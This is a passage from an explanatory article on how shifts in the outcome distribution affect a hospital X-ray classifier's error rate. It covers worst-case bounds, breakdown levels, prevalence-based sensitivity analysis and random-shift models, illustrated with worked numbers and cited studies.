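The worst case requires the two risks to move in opposite directions, which can happen. The new strain described earlier, which made fewer ill patients' X-rays opaque, divided the odds of illness by 1.6 for opaque images and multiplied them by 2.5 for clear ones. Other worst cases are harder to believe. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) looks for the worst-case accuracy of a diagnostic model whose inputs include whether a doctor ordered a test. In that worst case, doctors order fewer tests for sick patients and more for healthy ones. A hospital should therefore check which change produces the extreme figure before acting on it.

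"A factor of 2" also means different things in different papers. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) allows the probability of each outcome to double or halve at most. This limit applies to being healthy as well as being ill, so P(ill|opaque) could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.74. One version in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits only the probability of the outcome itself, here being ill, which would allow 0.24 to 0.94.

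### The smallest change that would overturn a decision

It is often easier to start from the decision and work backwards. Suppose the hospital would stop using the classifier if its error rate exceeded 22%. By the steps above, the highest possible error rate for a given G is

0.31 · G/(G + 0.89) + 0.69 · G/(G + 40.5)

This reaches 22% when G is about 1.5. If the odds have changed by less than that factor for both kinds of image, the decision to keep the classifier is safe. If the hospital could tolerate an error rate of 30%, the critical G would be about 3.4. A change larger than the critical G could overturn the decision, but not every such change does. For example, the outbreak multiplies the odds by 3.9, but the error rate falls to 13%.

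A smaller change in P(Y|X) can reverse a decision between two models. Under covariate shift, a rule that calls everybody healthy misclassifies 16% of patients, while the classifier misclassifies 18%. The two rules differ only on opaque images, so the comparison reverses once P(ill|opaque) passes 0.5, which takes a G of only 90/80, or 1.125. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) derives the exact range for comparisons of this kind, using the Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

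Rambachan and colleagues call the critical value the "breakdown" level. They studied personal loans at an Australian bank, which knew who had defaulted only among applicants who received a loan. If the other applicants had been just like the borrowers, the bank's credit score would have been more accurate for people with higher incomes. They report how different the other applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear. In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler propose a related measure of how unstable an estimate is when the distribution changes. *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* (2026) extends the measure to other assumptions and describes the original version as finding the smallest covariate shift that changes the sign of an estimated treatment effect.

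### Where the limit could come from

A critical G of 1.5 is reassuring only if changes of that size are unlikely. Images alone cannot establish this, so a limit on the size of the change has to come from another source.

One possible source is the prevalence. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, assume that the odds change by the same factor for every patient, as in the shifts that Tasche studies. A plausible range for the prevalence then gives a plausible range for the factor. In the running example, a prevalence between 10% and 23% corresponds to a factor between 0.5 and 2, and the error rate then lies between 14% and 22%. This range is narrower than the 12% to 25% for G = 2 because the assumption prevents the two risks from moving in opposite directions, which the hospital would need a reason to rule out.

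Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the method to heart disease patients who had surgery. The source was 430 patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target was 337 who had joined. The outcome was death within ten years, and 18.6% of the source patients died in that time. When the target's death rate was allowed to be anywhere from half to double that figure, the odds of death could fall by about 60% or rise to 3.5 times their old value. The model's estimated Brier risk ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

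Most of that spread comes directly from the assumed number of deaths. A rule that predicted 18.6% for everybody would have a Brier risk between 0.09 and 0.27 over the same range. So a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the model is fragile, and the analyst should run the same calculation for a simple alternative.

Substitute labels can also limit how far P(ill|x) could have moved. Rambachan and colleagues consider a substitute label that agrees with the outcome equally often whether or not the outcome was recorded. P(ill|x) can then differ from the share of positive substitute labels by at most the rate of disagreement. In the earlier radiology example, 53% of reports on opaque images were positive, and 15% disagreed with the laboratory. If the deployment reports are also 53% positive and disagree equally often, P(ill|opaque) is between 0.38 and 0.68. Assuming an equal rate of disagreement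 is weaker than assuming fixed error rates for ill and healthy patients separately, but a new reporting template can still violate it. With the template that raised positive reports to 71%, the same calculation gives 0.56 to 0.86, which excludes the true value of 0.47.

A small sample of outcomes is even better. If 54 of 115 deployment patients with opaque images are ill, the confidence interval for the proportion ill is 0.38 to 0.56, which corresponds to a G of about 1.5 for those images. Outcomes from earlier sites can show which values of G are common, but the same doubts apply about how similar the next site will be.

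### Predicting the change from the covariates

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) suggest in *Beyond Reweighting* that the observed shift in P(X) might predict the size of the unobserved shift in P(Y|X). They used data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, a total of 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Because every site recorded outcomes, they could predict one site's result from another's and check the prediction.

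Assuming covariate shift and reweighting one site's participants to resemble another's produced confidence intervals that missed the second site's result too often, so the conditional distribution had changed by more than a negligible amount. But the conditional shift was often no larger than the covariate shift. This pattern appeared only after standardising both shifts by dividing each by the natural spread of the quantity that shifted.

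Their explanation is a **random-shift model**. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) describes it as a random reweighting of the joint distribution of X and Y, in which different parts of the data space gain or lose probability by chance. Suppose a population consists of 100 equally common groups of patients, each with its own combination of image and outcome. The classifier is wrong about 18 groups, and 31 have opaque images. Now let each group grow or shrink by 20% at random:

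| | Share before | Typical random change (points) | Natural spread, √[share × (1 − share)] | Change ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque images | 31% | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Classifier errors | 18% | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The standardised changes in errors and in image features are the same size because the same random process produces both. The hospital can't see the change in errors, but it can estimate the strength of the process from changes in the share of opaque images and in other image features. The same reasoning applies to the part of the errors that the images don't explain, which is the part a conditional shift affects.

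Worst-case ranges can be too wide because random changes mostly cancel. In the model, if all 18 of the groups with errors happened to grow by 20%, the error rate would rise by 3.6 points instead of the typical 0.8, and a worst-case analysis has to allow for this. Jin and colleagues used the observed covariate shift to set the width of their intervals. These were reliable, and narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst conditional shift within a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

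Worst-case methods keep their guarantee for any shift within the limit, random or not. For example, *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) reweights for covariate shift and then widens a model's prediction intervals to cover the worst conditional shift of a given size. Which approach is better depends on whether the real change is more like the combined effect of many small random changes or the effect of one large cause.

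### Does the pattern hold for images?

The replication projects were a favourable setting for a random-shift model because every site followed a common protocol. Jin and colleagues also exclude deliberate changes in recruitment from the scope of their findings. A hospital that opens a new referral route or buys a scanner has made a deliberate change. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which builds on the same model, describes one of its own assumptions as strong and cites the replication studies as empirical support for it.

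A rewritten diagnostic rule fits the pattern even less well, because it moves many labels in the same direction and need not affect the images. If the images stay the same, every measure of covariate shift is zero, so the pattern would predict no conditional shift. The relabelled NIH X-rays are a real example, with identical images and quite different labels.

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses a somewhat more realistic model that combines a systematic shift with a random one. But it assumes the systematic part is stable and learnable, much like a covariate shift, and that assumption does not fit a new reporting rule.

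Constructed examples confirm that covariate shift can be small when conditional shift is large, and vice versa. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) measures the two separately on real data with four artificial types of shift, and finds all four combinations of small and large. Because the researchers built these shifts, the result doesn't show how often a small covariate shift hides a large conditional one in practice.

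No published study appears to have tested the pattern on image data. Chen and Xia come closest, estimating both kinds of shift on ColoredMNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. To cope with poor overlap, they pair each source image with similar deployment images and compare the labels within pairs. Their resulting error bound tracked the true error closely on the digits and less closely on PACS. But the method needs deployment labels, and they didn't test whether one shift predicts the size of the other.

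Their estimate is also too high when the image doesn't determine the outcome, as they acknowledge. In the running example, two patients with opaque X-rays have different diagnoses about half the time. Comparing the source population with itself in this way would give an average change of about 0.12 instead of zero. When the image leaves the diagnosis uncertain, this error could hide a moderate real change.

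A proper test would need many hospitals that recorded the same outcome in the same way, ideally including some that had changed their scanners or rules. The public chest X-ray collections are poorly suited to this because most of their labels come from reports. For now, a hospital can reasonably choose a larger G if its images have changed a lot, but a small change doesn't justify choosing a smaller G.
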